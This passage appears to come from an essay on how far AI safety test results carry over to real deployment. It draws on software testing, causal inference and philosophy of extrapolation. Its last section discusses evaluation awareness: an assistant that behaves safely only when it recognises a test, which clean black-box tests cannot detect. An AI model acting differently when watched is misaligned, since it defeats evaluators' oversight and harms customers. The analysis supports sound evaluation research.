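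Exceptions can return even when the system passes if the new test partly overlaps with the old one, as tests in Spanish and Portuguese might. Claveau and Grenier searched their model numerically and found that making the consequences slightly more independent did not strengthen confirmation in about 28% of parameter combinations. They warn against reading this share as a probability, since nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with many exceptions. The developer can avoid the exceptions caused by partial overlap by completely changing both the setting and the judge, which in their model always gives more support than changing neither.

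### Random tests and divided tests

Software engineers have studied a similar choice since the 1980s. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes, each containing inputs the program should handle the same way, and tests some from every class. In random testing, the tester draws the same number of inputs without regard to the classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that partition testing usually had only a small advantage, even though it covers every class.

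If a program fails on a share θ of inputs, *n* random tests reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the tester runs *n*ᵢ tests in class *i*, which has failure rate θᵢ, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − θ₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − θ_K)^*n*_K.

Suppose a system's inputs fall into 50 equally common classes, partition testing runs one test in each, and all the failures are in one class. No other arrangement of failures among equal classes gives partition testing a larger advantage over random testing. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the system fails on 5% of inputs in the bad class, so partition testing has a 5% chance of revealing a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. If the overall rate is 1 in 100, the chances are 50% and 39%. In this model, random testing is always at least about 63% as likely as partition testing to reveal a failure, and the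 ratio is that low only when the number of classes is close to one divided by the overall failure rate.

Hamlet and Taylor also tried a more realistic simulation by Duran and Ntafos, in which classes differ in size and failure rate. In one case, 32 random tests matched the average effectiveness of 25 tests from separate classes. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the share of failure-prone ones and how uniformly the inputs within a class behaved, random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing. It fell to 77% only in a version where failure-prone classes were rarer in use. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only from extra tests where failures are likely, so dividing the inputs into classes doesn't help much if the tester doesn't know which classes are likely to fail.

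Partition testing can also do worse than random testing if the dangerous class receives less than its share of the tests. A developer can prevent this by testing each class in proportion to its share of traffic. The chance of finding a failure is then at least as high as with random testing, wherever the failures are.

### Finding faults and estimating a harm rate

The simulations count a suite as successful if it reveals any failure, even one that customers would almost never encounter. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish finding failures from gaining confidence in everyday performance. Testers looking for failures should choose unusual inputs that are likely to cause them, but gaining confidence requires inputs that resemble ordinary use, which may seldom cause a failure.

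Suppose 91% of the shop's conversations are simple questions about orders, and nine other kinds, including conversations with attachments, make up 1% each. The assistant does harm in 5% of conversations with attachments and in no others, so its overall harm rate is 1 in 2,000. The developer can test 500 conversations drawn at random or 50 of each kind. The middle column below shows how often the developer would find this fault under each plan. The last column shows what the developer could say about an assistant that passed all 500 tests.

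| Plan for 500 tests | Chance of finding the attachment fault | 95% upper bound on the overall harm rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 22% | 0.6% |
| 50 of each kind | 92% | 5.3% |

Testing 50 of each kind is much better at finding the fault because it includes ten times as many attachments. But it includes only 50 questions about orders, which make up nearly all the shop's traffic, and passing all 50 cannot rule out a harm rate of 5.8% on those questions. The raw failure rate would also be too high. It would average 2.5 failures in 500 tests, or 0.5%, which is ten times the true harm rate. The developer could correct this by weighting each kind by its share of traffic, but the suite would still have too few questions about orders.

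Hamlet and Taylor consider targeted tests the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that ordinary use would reveal them too late. But once the shop's engineers have fixed every fault the attachment tests expose, a clean rerun of those tests gives little reason to think no other faults remain.

### Suite size and code coverage

Statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that a test suite runs, is a direct measure of one kind of breadth. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a suite will find. They drew 31,000 random suites from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs, taking 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on) for each program. They used a tool to make thousands of small changes to a program, such as reversing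 a condition or deleting a call, and counted how many of the altered versions each suite caught.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that larger suites caught more faults, with a moderate to very high correlation. Suites with more coverage also caught more, but they tended to be larger. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught typically fell to between low and moderate. More demanding kinds of coverage showed no stronger correlation. They concluded that developers can use coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but that it is a poor target. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a review with the same title as their paper, went a little further, attributing most of the predictive value to the number of tests.

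Every suite in the experiment was drawn from existing tests, so the experiment cannot show what a new kind of test would have caught. Inozemtseva and Holmes also excluded any altered version that the full collection missed, assuming that the change had no effect on the program's behaviour. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of harmless changes. This step removed 35% of the altered versions of one program, Apache POI. Similarly, drawing thousands of suites from its existing English requests could show the shop how quickly those requests become redundant, but not what the first request with an attachment would reveal.

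Eight of the twelve studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed had reached a different conclusion, that at least one type of coverage was related to fault detection independently of suite size. One of the twelve, Gopinath and colleagues' *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), appeared at the same conference and compared suites across many open-source projects, because developers usually have one suite to assess rather than several to choose from. Of the kinds of coverage it tested, statement coverage best predicted the faults caught, and adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that size and coverage overlap so much that the model may have been unable to separate their effects. The dispute continued online, where *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015) raised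 concerns about the suggestion that coverage offers little beyond the number of tests.

There is good reason to doubt comparisons at a fixed size, because developers normally increase coverage by writing more tests. Holding size constant therefore removes part of the benefit of aiming for coverage. Random suites of the same size also differ in coverage by chance, whereas a developer would look for the gaps and fill them. Holmes returned to the problem with Chen, Gopinath and other colleagues (2020), comparing coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing. They also proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals, such as running every statement, represents a given fault. A developer could use it to check whether the goals lead to tests that reveal the faults that matter, which seems more useful than asking whether coverage works in general.

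Adding more machine-written tests can quickly stop helping. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected incorrect programs from programming contests and recorded which official tests each one failed. For each contest problem, they counted the independent failure patterns, meaning those that are not combinations of the others, and used that count as the base number of tests. They then had language models write up to five times as many. The share of incorrect programs caught rose most when the base number was doubled, and levelled off between three and five times the base.

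How the model wrote the tests mattered more than how many it wrote. Tests that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote directly, as inputs and outputs, caught 19% of the incorrect programs. The tests caught 58% when the model instead wrote code to generate random and unusual inputs, and a correct program supplied the outputs. Changing the number of tests almost never changed which method did best.

Duplicates also made weak tests look strong. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the incorrect programs when Luo and colleagues used every submission, but just over half when they removed redundant failure patterns. Many people make the same simple mistakes, so a method can score well by catching them repeatedly while missing rarer ones. The base number is also limited because it includes only the patterns that the official tests reveal. Some generated tests made programs crash or run out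 of time where the official tests had recorded only a wrong answer.

### Coverage measures for language models

Hamlet and Taylor's calculations use only the failure rates of different classes of input, so they apply to language models as well as to ordinary software. Statement coverage is harder to apply, because a single prompt runs nearly all the code of a typical language model. Coverage would be almost the same for a request for toxic gas and a question about a kettle. The Java study also relied on small code changes to imitate programmers' mistakes, but a harmful behavior that a model learned in training may not correspond to any faulty line of code. The diminishing returns seen with the contest programs probably have a counterpart in any suite of similar prompts. But the method for finding the base number needs a collection of known faulty systems that fail the same tests every time,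 and language models do not always do that.

Researchers have tried measuring the breadth of a test suite by counting the neurons it activates instead of the lines of code it runs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that this is a poor guide to safety testing because most neural activity has nothing to do with harm. When they added harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, five neuron-based measures rose by an average of 21.56%. A developer who trusted those measures would have judged the suite broader, even though the added prompts did not test safety at all.

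Their alternative, Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, looks for directions in the model's internal activity that are related to harm. It works in three steps:

1. The tester gives the model 100 harmful prompts from a range of categories and records the activity in its middle layers. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 main directions in which the activity differs from prompt to prompt.
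2. For each prompt in the test suite, the tester measures how far the model's activity extends along each direction.
3. Six measures summarise the results. The simplest gives the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly. Another gives the share of *pairs* of directions that some prompt activates together.

Wei and colleagues designed these measures to rise when a suite gains successful attacks, but not when it gains paraphrases or harmless prompts. They tested this by expanding a suite in several ways, always to the same size, so suite size could not explain the differences. On SORRY-Bench, averaged over three models, new harmful prompts raised the simplest measure by 5.18%, paraphrases of existing prompts raised it by 0.58%, and harmless prompts did not raise it at all. In another experiment, coverage rose as suites of 100 prompts included more categories of harm.

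The measures did not always behave as intended. For the model Vicuna on another benchmark, paraphrases raised the simplest measure by 7.07%, more than the 2.25% from new prompts. Successful attacks on SORRY-Bench raised it by 5.01%, slightly less than new prompts, although the attacks did better on some of the other measures. The three models tested each have about seven billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the shop would not have if it rented its model from a supplier. The directions come from the initial 100 prompts, so a suite could score well and still omit a kind of harm that those prompts did not cover.

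A developer with the necessary access could use such a measure to choose among candidate tests. Out of 5,000 requests, the shop might keep the few hundred that add the most coverage and use the time it saves to test new settings.

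## Causal homogeneity between test and real use

A new test setting is worth building only if the assistant's behaviour there helps predict its behaviour with customers. Kaur showed that passing a test does not, by itself, put an upper limit on harm in deployment.

To get a limit, the developer has to assume something that links the tests to real use. A simple version has two parts: no kind of conversation is more than *w* times as common in use as in the tests, and the assistant does harm equally often in each kind wherever it occurs. Let *Q*(*x*) be the share of tests of kind *x*, *P*(*x*) the share of customers' conversations, and *h*(*x*) the harm rate. Then

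Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ *w* Σ *Q*(*x*)*h*(*x*),

so the harm rate in use is at most *w* times the harm rate in the tests. If *w* is 12, 3,000 clean tests bound the harm rate in use at 1.2% instead of 0.1%, and the shop needs 36,000 clean tests to support its promise of 1 in 1,000. More tests do help here. But if the tests leave out a kind of conversation altogether, no value of *w* is large enough.

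The assumption that each kind of conversation is equally harmful in the tests and in real use depends on *causal homogeneity*, which means that the causes of the behaviour work the same way in both. Causal homogeneity is much harder to check than *w*, which the developer can estimate by counting conversations.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

On the mix of conversations, Kaur found that test prompts resemble one another much more than they resemble real queries. The test prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the real queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The result was much the same whether Kaur measured similarity by shared words or with a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

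By other measures, which compare whole collections, the two benchmarks differ from each other about as much as they differ from the real queries. A developer who runs both therefore has no reason to think that real use lies between them.

The real queries came from ordinary use, so finding out how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks would require a large public collection of such attacks. Kaur knows of no such collection and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

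Similar wording also doesn't reliably predict harm. An assistant can respond in opposite ways to two nearly identical requests if only one names a real customer, and it can cause harm on requests with no words in common because it relies on whatever it reads in an attachment. Kaur's comparison is good evidence that these benchmarks and ordinary use have different mixes of prompts, but it doesn't show whether the harm rate is higher or lower in use.

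### A changed mix of situations

Suppose the shop's assistant does harm in 0.1% of conversations when it only chats and in 2% when it uses its account tools. Most of the tests are chat-only because those are easier to build, but most customers need the tools.

| | Chat only | With tools | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests | 95% | 5% | 0.195% |
| Share of real conversations | 40% | 60% | 1.24% |

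The harm rate in use, 1.24%, is more than six times the 0.195% rate in the tests. Running more tests in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 0.195% more precise. The 95% interval narrows from about 0.07% to 0.32% with 5,000 tests to between 0.183% and 0.207% with 500,000, and neither interval includes the rate in use.

The developer can correct the error by *reweighting*, which means estimating the harm rate separately for chat and for tools, then weighting each rate by its share of real conversations. This gives 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%. The developer needs no new tests, only a count of how often customers need the tools.

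Even after correction, a suite in the wrong proportions gives an imprecise estimate. Only 250 of the 5,000 tests used the tools, so the corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.53 percentage points. If 3,000 had used the tools, the standard error would be about 0.16 points.

### Changed causes

Now suppose the 2% rate does not hold in real use. The developer ran the tool tests on mock customer accounts, and with real accounts the assistant does harm in 6% of the conversations that use the tools. The true overall rate is then 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 6% = 3.64%. Reweighting would still give 1.24%, even after a million tests on mock accounts.

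Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which a studied population can differ from the one of interest:

- The distribution of conditions can differ, as when 60% of conversations use the tools instead of 5%.
- The strength of a cause can differ. Pressure from the user might weaken the assistant's refusals slightly when a tester follows a script, and a great deal when an angry customer improvises.
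- The causal structure can differ, so that a path from cause to effect exists in only one place. In use, the assistant's e-mails reach people who answer them, while in the tests nobody does.

Reweighting adjusts only the distribution, and it can make an estimate worse if the other levels differ. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra teaching makes schooling more effective in one population, because pupils review what they have learned, and less effective in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Suppose the effect of schooling is *b* + *gW*, where *W* is the amount of extra teaching. In an invented case, *b* is 2 in both populations, *g* is 1 in the studied population, and *W* is 1 there and 3 in the target. The measured effect is 3, and adjusting for the extra teaching raises the prediction to 5. But if *g* is −1 in the target, the true effect is −1, which is closer to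 the unadjusted 3 than to the adjusted 5.

An apparent change in causes is sometimes an unrecorded change in the mix of conversations. For example, the assistant might do harm in 11% of tool conversations when the customer's record includes old e-mails and in 1% when it doesn't. If a tenth of the mock accounts and half of the real ones include e-mails, the overall rates with tools are 2% in testing and 6% in real use, which is the gap that reweighting failed to correct. Once the developer separates accounts with e-mails from those without, the rates within each group are the same in testing and real use, and reweighting works again.

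Unlike adding more cases, sorting them along a well-chosen dimension can therefore turn a difference in causes into a difference in the mix of cases. But the tests must include some cases of each kind. If real e-mails sometimes contain instructions addressed to the assistant and none of the mock ones do, the developer has no test rate for such e-mails to reweight.

### When reweighting is justified

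Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out conditions under which a result measured in one population can be carried to another. They start with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York City, where people are older on average. Let *x* be the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* a person's age. The notation do(*x*) means that researchers assign treatment *x*, rather than observe who chooses it, and P∗ stands for probabilities in New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

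P∗(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P∗(*z*),

where the sum runs over all ages. The effects by age come from the trial in Los Angeles, and the age distribution comes from New York. In the shop's case, *x* is the assistant, *y* is harm, *z* is whether the conversation uses the tools, and the formula gives the calculation that produced 1.24%.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that the sum resembles a century-old method for standardising population statistics. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review of that later popular book, disputes the book's claim that such problems used to look hopeless, pointing out that statisticians already had regression models with interactions, multilevel models and poststratification (reweighting by group). The objection is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, but Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution is a method for deciding whether the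 sum gives the right answer, which depends on why the two populations differ.

In another of their examples, the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the treatment may also affect them differently. If they are the same age as people in Los Angeles but acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

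The shop could easily make this mistake with message length. Suppose the assistant does harm in 2% of messages that contain a pasted document and in no others. In the tests, 10% of messages contain a document. Messages with a document are long 90% of the time, and the rest are long 10% of the time. The developer records only the length, and finds a harm rate of 1% for long messages and 0.024% for short ones. Long messages make up 18% of the tests but half of real use. There are at least two possible reasons:

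| Why real messages are longer | True harm rate | Estimate after reweighting by length |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them contain a document | 1.0% | 0.51% |
| Customers write more, but only 10% of messages contain a document | 0.2% | 0.51% |

The estimate is wrong either way. The developer can find out whether it is too high or too low by counting the documents, but not by collecting more data on message length.

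The assistant can also change the mix. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if *z* is partly a result of *x*, the weights have to reflect how common each *z* is in the target population *under x*. Suppose the shop's old assistant used the tools in 20% of conversations. Applying that share to the new assistant's harm rates gives an overall rate of 0.48%. But if the new assistant uses its tools in 60% of conversations, a figure the old logs don't contain, the overall rate is 1.24%.

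Pearl and Bareinboim track such differences with *selection diagrams*. They take an ordinary causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a square node, labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In the shop's diagram, an arrow runs from tool use to harm. If an S points only to tool use, only the mix may differ, so reweighting is justified. If an S also points to harm, the assistant may do harm at a different rate even when it uses the tools equally often, so the developer can't rely on the rates from the tests. If an S points to every variable, the developer has no grounds for applying any of the test results to real use.

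Leaving out an S arrow means assuming that a mechanism is the same in testing and in real use, and test data alone cannot justify that assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim treat it as coming from scientific knowledge of the case. They suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing what might go wrong looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A developer who warns that test results may not reflect real use has declared a threat. Listing the mechanisms that the developer believes are the same would be more useful, because others could then challenge those beliefs.

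### The extrapolator's circle

To decide where the S arrows belong, the developer needs to know about real use, but knows little about it before launch. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this problem for biology and social science in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews at length.

The easiest policy, which Steel calls *simple induction*, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two settings, because ignorance leaves fewer reasons for doubt. Reiss (2017), in *Against External Validity*, adds that if any difference counts as a reason for doubt, the policy never allows extrapolation, because two settings always differ somehow. If only compelling reasons count, it allows many bad inferences.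 Simple induction works when an effect is so large that the differences hardly matter, as with parachutes, but a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is small enough that they could matter.

The alternative is to show that the same causes operate in both places. This seems to require knowing how they work in the target, but anyone who knew that would not need the study. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. If the shop had to check thousands of real conversations for harm to confirm that its tests were realistic, it could use those conversations to estimate the harm rate directly.

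Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the system they can study. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. If every route to the outcome passes through one late stage, a bottleneck, they can often make the comparison there. If the original cause still affects that stage in the target, no earlier difference has blocked it.

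Steel's main case is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, was common among them, and a trial on humans would have been unethical. To find out which animal was the better guide, researchers compared stages of the process:

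1. In the first phase of metabolism, all three species handle the poison similarly.
2. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not.
3. In the livers of living rats, the product binds to DNA at sites containing guanine, one of the four DNA bases, and the cells show unusually many mutations of a particular type. Human cells in the laboratory showed the same type of mutation.

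The rat was therefore the better model. Rats also had less of the damaged DNA than humans, which suggests that the effect in humans is at least as large as the effect in rats. Trott cautions that comparing cells in a dish with cells in a living animal could distort this.

The method can show that a cause is relevant in the target, but not how large its effect is, so it could not establish that a harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. It also requires detailed knowledge of the process. Reiss objects that mechanisms in biology and society are hard to learn even in the system under study, and that scientists often understand them only long after they have accepted the causal claim.

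Khosrowi's objection concerns timing. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were looking for the cause of something they had observed. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation, whereas *predictive* extrapolation concerns an intervention that nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and an agency wants to distribute them in another, where people might use them for fishing. Until someone distributes nets there, statistics from the second region contain no information about how people use them. The shop faces the same problem before launch, because no customer has spoken to the new assistant.

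Khosrowi suggests gathering other kinds of evidence. The agency could test the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region and ask residents what they would do with a net. Similarly, the shop could run the new assistant on old customer messages without sending its replies, and ask its support staff what customers attach and how they behave after a refusal. Khosrowi accepts that people may predict their own behaviour badly or have reasons to misreport it, but prefers such evidence to merely hoping that the two populations are alike.

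An intervention can change its target enough to make a previously correct description wrong. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone benefited. But growing two crops required quick harvests, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and wages fell. Landowners also stopped providing the feasts and bonuses that had secured them workers. Launching the shop's assistant could have a similar effect. If customers discover that it grants refunds more easily than the staff did, they will share the wording that works, and the next month's requests will differ from any the developer could have collected beforehand.

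### Process tracing for a language model

A developer can test the same language model that customers will use, with identical parameters, which avoids the difference between species that complicates tests on laboratory rats. The input, the scaffold and the people still change between testing and real use. Because a model can process two inputs in different ways, its behavior in the two settings may have different causes.

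Steel's method is easiest to apply to the software around the model. If the assistant can obtain a home address only through the lookup tool, that tool is a bottleneck through which every disclosure from the shop's records must pass. The developer can check whether the software blocks the same calls to the tool in use as in the tests. Customers may phrase their requests in ways that no tester imagined, but a disclosure still requires a call to the tool. Instructions for making a toxic gas have no such bottleneck, because the model can write them from what it learned in training.

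For harms of that kind, a developer with access to the model's internal activity could try to trace the process inside it:

1. Find a pattern of activity that precedes refusals in the tests.
2. Suppress the pattern. If the refusals stop, it is probably part of their cause.
3. Give the model harmful requests from past customers, and check whether the same pattern appears and whether suppressing it has the same effect.

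Checking for the same pattern in tests and real use might require far fewer real conversations than measuring a rare harm. However, the model could have another route to a harmful answer that bypasses this pattern and that only certain customers' requests would trigger. Finding the pattern in both places would make the refusals easier to trust, but it would not show how often the model gives harmful answers.

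A developer without such access can instead vary the input, for example by rewording the request for toxic gas politely. Adding bluntly worded harmless requests makes the test more informative, because an assistant that reacts to bluntness will refuse those too. The cause of a refusal may also be present only in testing. If the model refuses because it recognises a test, its refusals can't be used to predict how it will respond to customers.

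### Evidence for a particular use

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether a result is valid in general. In *Well-Ordered Science*, Cartwright (2006) criticises the idea that science produces "off-the-shelf" results, which researchers establish once and anyone can then use. In one example, which Cartwright takes from the philosopher Jerry Ravetz, randomised trials show that a fertiliser is safe and effective. A company then ships it, with instructions in English, to a distant country with steep slopes and no tradition of using fertiliser. Farmers apply 10 or 12 times the tested dose just before heavy rain, the run-off poisons the river, and the crops do not benefit. The trials may have been faultless, but the fertiliser's safety in that country also depended on the slopes, the instructions and the farmers.

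A supplier's statement that its model refuses harmful requests can become an off-the-shelf result in the same way. The supplier may have tested the model carefully, but the shop then adds its own instructions, tools and customer records. In Cartwright's view, what justifies a claim depends on how the claim will be used, so the shop needs evidence about the assistant it has built.

Reiss goes further and proposes that researchers stop asking whether results are externally valid. They should instead start with a hypothesis about the target, ask what evidence it requires, and try to rule out the alternatives. Studies of something other than the target can still provide some of that evidence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer notes that every known human carcinogen adequately tested on animals has caused cancer in at least one species. A positive animal study therefore supports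 the hypothesis that a substance causes cancer in humans, even if nobody has shown that the animal resembles a human in the relevant way. Animal studies can also make a hypothesis more specific. Vinyl chloride caused a very rare liver tumour in rats and mice, and when the same tumour appeared in people exposed to the chemical, other explanations were hard to believe.

The same approach would work for safety tests if they had a comparable record. If every assistant that later did serious harm had failed at least one test in a collection, passing the whole collection would be evidence of safety, whether or not the tests looked realistic. To establish that pattern, evaluators would need a record of deployed systems and the harm they later did, which is the same record they still largely lack for trait scores.

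Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, keep the term that Reiss wants to drop, but treat validity as a relation between a claim and the world. They write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions. In their fictional example, a laboratory finds that postcards threatening fines raise jury attendance by 10% in one Californian county, and concludes that enforcement messages cause people to turn up. The same postcards have no effect in the richer county next door. The first experiment may have been perfect, but the laboratory's conclusion did not specify the conditions (γ) under which the messages work.

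A claim of this form can be wrong in four places. Suppose the shop's developer concludes that safety training causes the assistant to protect private data in customer conversations:

- The cause may be something else, such as a filter that blocks blunt wording.
- The causal link may be spurious, because the trained version happened to get easier requests.
- The effect may be something else, because the judge counts an apology as protection even when the address has already gone out by e-mail.
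- The conditions may be narrower than the claim, because the effect disappears when the tools are on.

Reiss disagrees with Esterling and colleagues more about vocabulary than about practice. Both require the developer to state the conditions of use and defend the claim for those conditions. More tests under the original test conditions may help show that the causal link is real, but they do not address γ.

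If the evidence covers only some conditions, the developer can narrow the claim to those conditions. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI system should write a "Validity Case", which states the exact claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its application. If the evidence fails, the possible responses include permitting a narrower use or withdrawing the claim. In their example, research has shown that a system can detect a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic would need further evidence.

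The developer can also change how the system is used to match the tests. Reiss describes how the designers of the American radio spectrum auctions tried different rules in laboratory experiments, then ran the real auction by the rules that had worked best. The shop could similarly launch its product with the account tools off, accept no attachments, and end conversations after twenty messages, which would prevent many untested situations. It could then lift each restriction after testing the conditions it excluded. This seems the most practical response to causal differences that nobody can measure in advance, although the shop cannot control how its customers behave.

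Reiss points out that a series of increasingly realistic experiments need not approach the right answer, because the remaining distortions can interact. For example, adding the account tools to a safety test while keeping the tidy mock records might make the assistant look safer than it did in the less realistic test.

### Carrying old evidence into a new context

Developers often have a long operating record from one context and want to know how far it counts as evidence in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors tend to count either all of the old evidence or none of it. They propose an alternative, using the case of a self-driving car that has driven through winter in a city without a failure and will now drive there in summer. The car and the roads stay the same. The claim to be supported is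 that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios.

The assessor does not have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, only to state three beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

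Many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The method updates each one on the clean record and reports the lowest resulting confidence. With 200 clean summer scenarios, that confidence is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. By this measure, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The gain then levels off because the assessor has allowed a 10% chance that summer is worse than winter, and a car that is safe in winter but dangerous in summer would also have a perfect winter record. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the ceiling depends on the assessor's beliefs and on the failure rates in the claims, not on the amount of winter driving alone.

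The exact figures need some caution. The paper omits the proof, and it is possible to write down a prior distribution that satisfies all three beliefs but gives lower confidence than the reported minimum:

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
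| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

After 200 clean summer scenarios, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.827 with no winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The published calculation may use a further assumption that the paper does not state. Confidence has a limit because no amount of clean winter driving can be evidence against the possibility in the last row of the table.

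The 90% belief rests on comparing the mix of scenarios in winter and summer driving. In the paper's example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The lower share is a reason to expect fewer failures in summer only if each kind of scenario is no more dangerous in summer than in winter. If low summer sun blinds the car's cameras in a way that winter rain never did, the comparison is misleading. The assessor therefore needs some evidence of causal homogeneity before choosing 90%.

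The shop would find it harder to defend such a belief about its own tests. The car moves from a season with more adverse scenarios to one with fewer, whereas the assistant will probably meet messier records and more persistent attackers in deployment than in testing. The method suits the shop better for a later change, such as extending an assistant that has served the public for a year to a group of customers with simpler requests. Even then, the model has to stay the same, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work. The shop could not use their result to treat one version's clean record as evidence that a new version is safe.

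## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

A language model may respond differently when something in a conversation suggests a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, correct or not, that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because researchers are watching them.

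The shop's assistant might recognise its tests by their mock accounts, which all opened on the same day and contain no complaints. If it refuses fraudulent refunds only when it sees such accounts, the test is causing the refusals, and that cause is absent when the assistant talks to customers. This breaks causal homogeneity and is unusually hard to repair. When old e-mails raised the harm rate, the developer could add old e-mails to the mock accounts. The developer can also remove individual signs of a test, but may not know which ones the model relies on. Reweighting fails too if the model recognises every test, because the developer then has no harm rate for conversations that the model does not recognise as tests.

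### The black-box argument

A *black-box* test records only what goes into a system and what comes out. There is a short argument that such tests cannot establish safety on their own:

1. A system could be able to tell every test in a suite from every real conversation.
2. Such a system could respond safely whenever it recognises a test, and harmfully in some real conversations.
3. Its test responses could then be identical to those of a system that is safe everywhere.
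4. The likelihood ratio between these two systems is then 1 for a single clean test, and 1ⁿ = 1 for *n* of them.
5. So no number of clean tests can distinguish between the two systems.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that such a system is possible. Suppose the developer starts 80% confident that the assistant is safe, with a 15% chance that it is openly unsafe and a 5% chance that it is unsafe only when it detects no sign of a test. A long run of clean tests practically rules out the openly unsafe system and raises confidence to 0.80/0.85, or 94%, but further clean tests cannot raise it higher. Whether the 5% is reasonable depends on what the developer knows about the model's training and inner workings.

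A developer can reject the conclusion by defending one of three further assumptions. The first is that the model cannot recognise all the tests. This is more plausible if the tests replay real conversations, because *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that awareness rates in such tests are much closer to those in real use. The second is that recognising a test doesn't affect the behaviour in question. The third is that it makes the model behave worse, so the tests overstate the harm. Each assumption about the model needs its own evidence. For some harms, the developer can avoid all three by relying on the surrounding software, such as a lookup tool with no access to home addresses.

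### When every test shares a cue

A larger suite may still help if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose there is an even chance that the assistant is safe and never does harm. An unsafe assistant does harm in 1% of the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests. In the first case, it recognises each test independently with a probability of 30%, so it passes *n* tests with probability (1 − 0.7 × 0.01)ⁿ. In the second case, there is a 30% chance that it recognises a cue present in every test, such as the mock accounts, and otherwise it recognises none of the tests, so it passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99ⁿ. The table gives the developer's confidence that the assistant is safe after it passes all *n* tests.

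| Clean tests | Independent recognition | One cue shared by every test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 64% |
| 500 | 97% | 77% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

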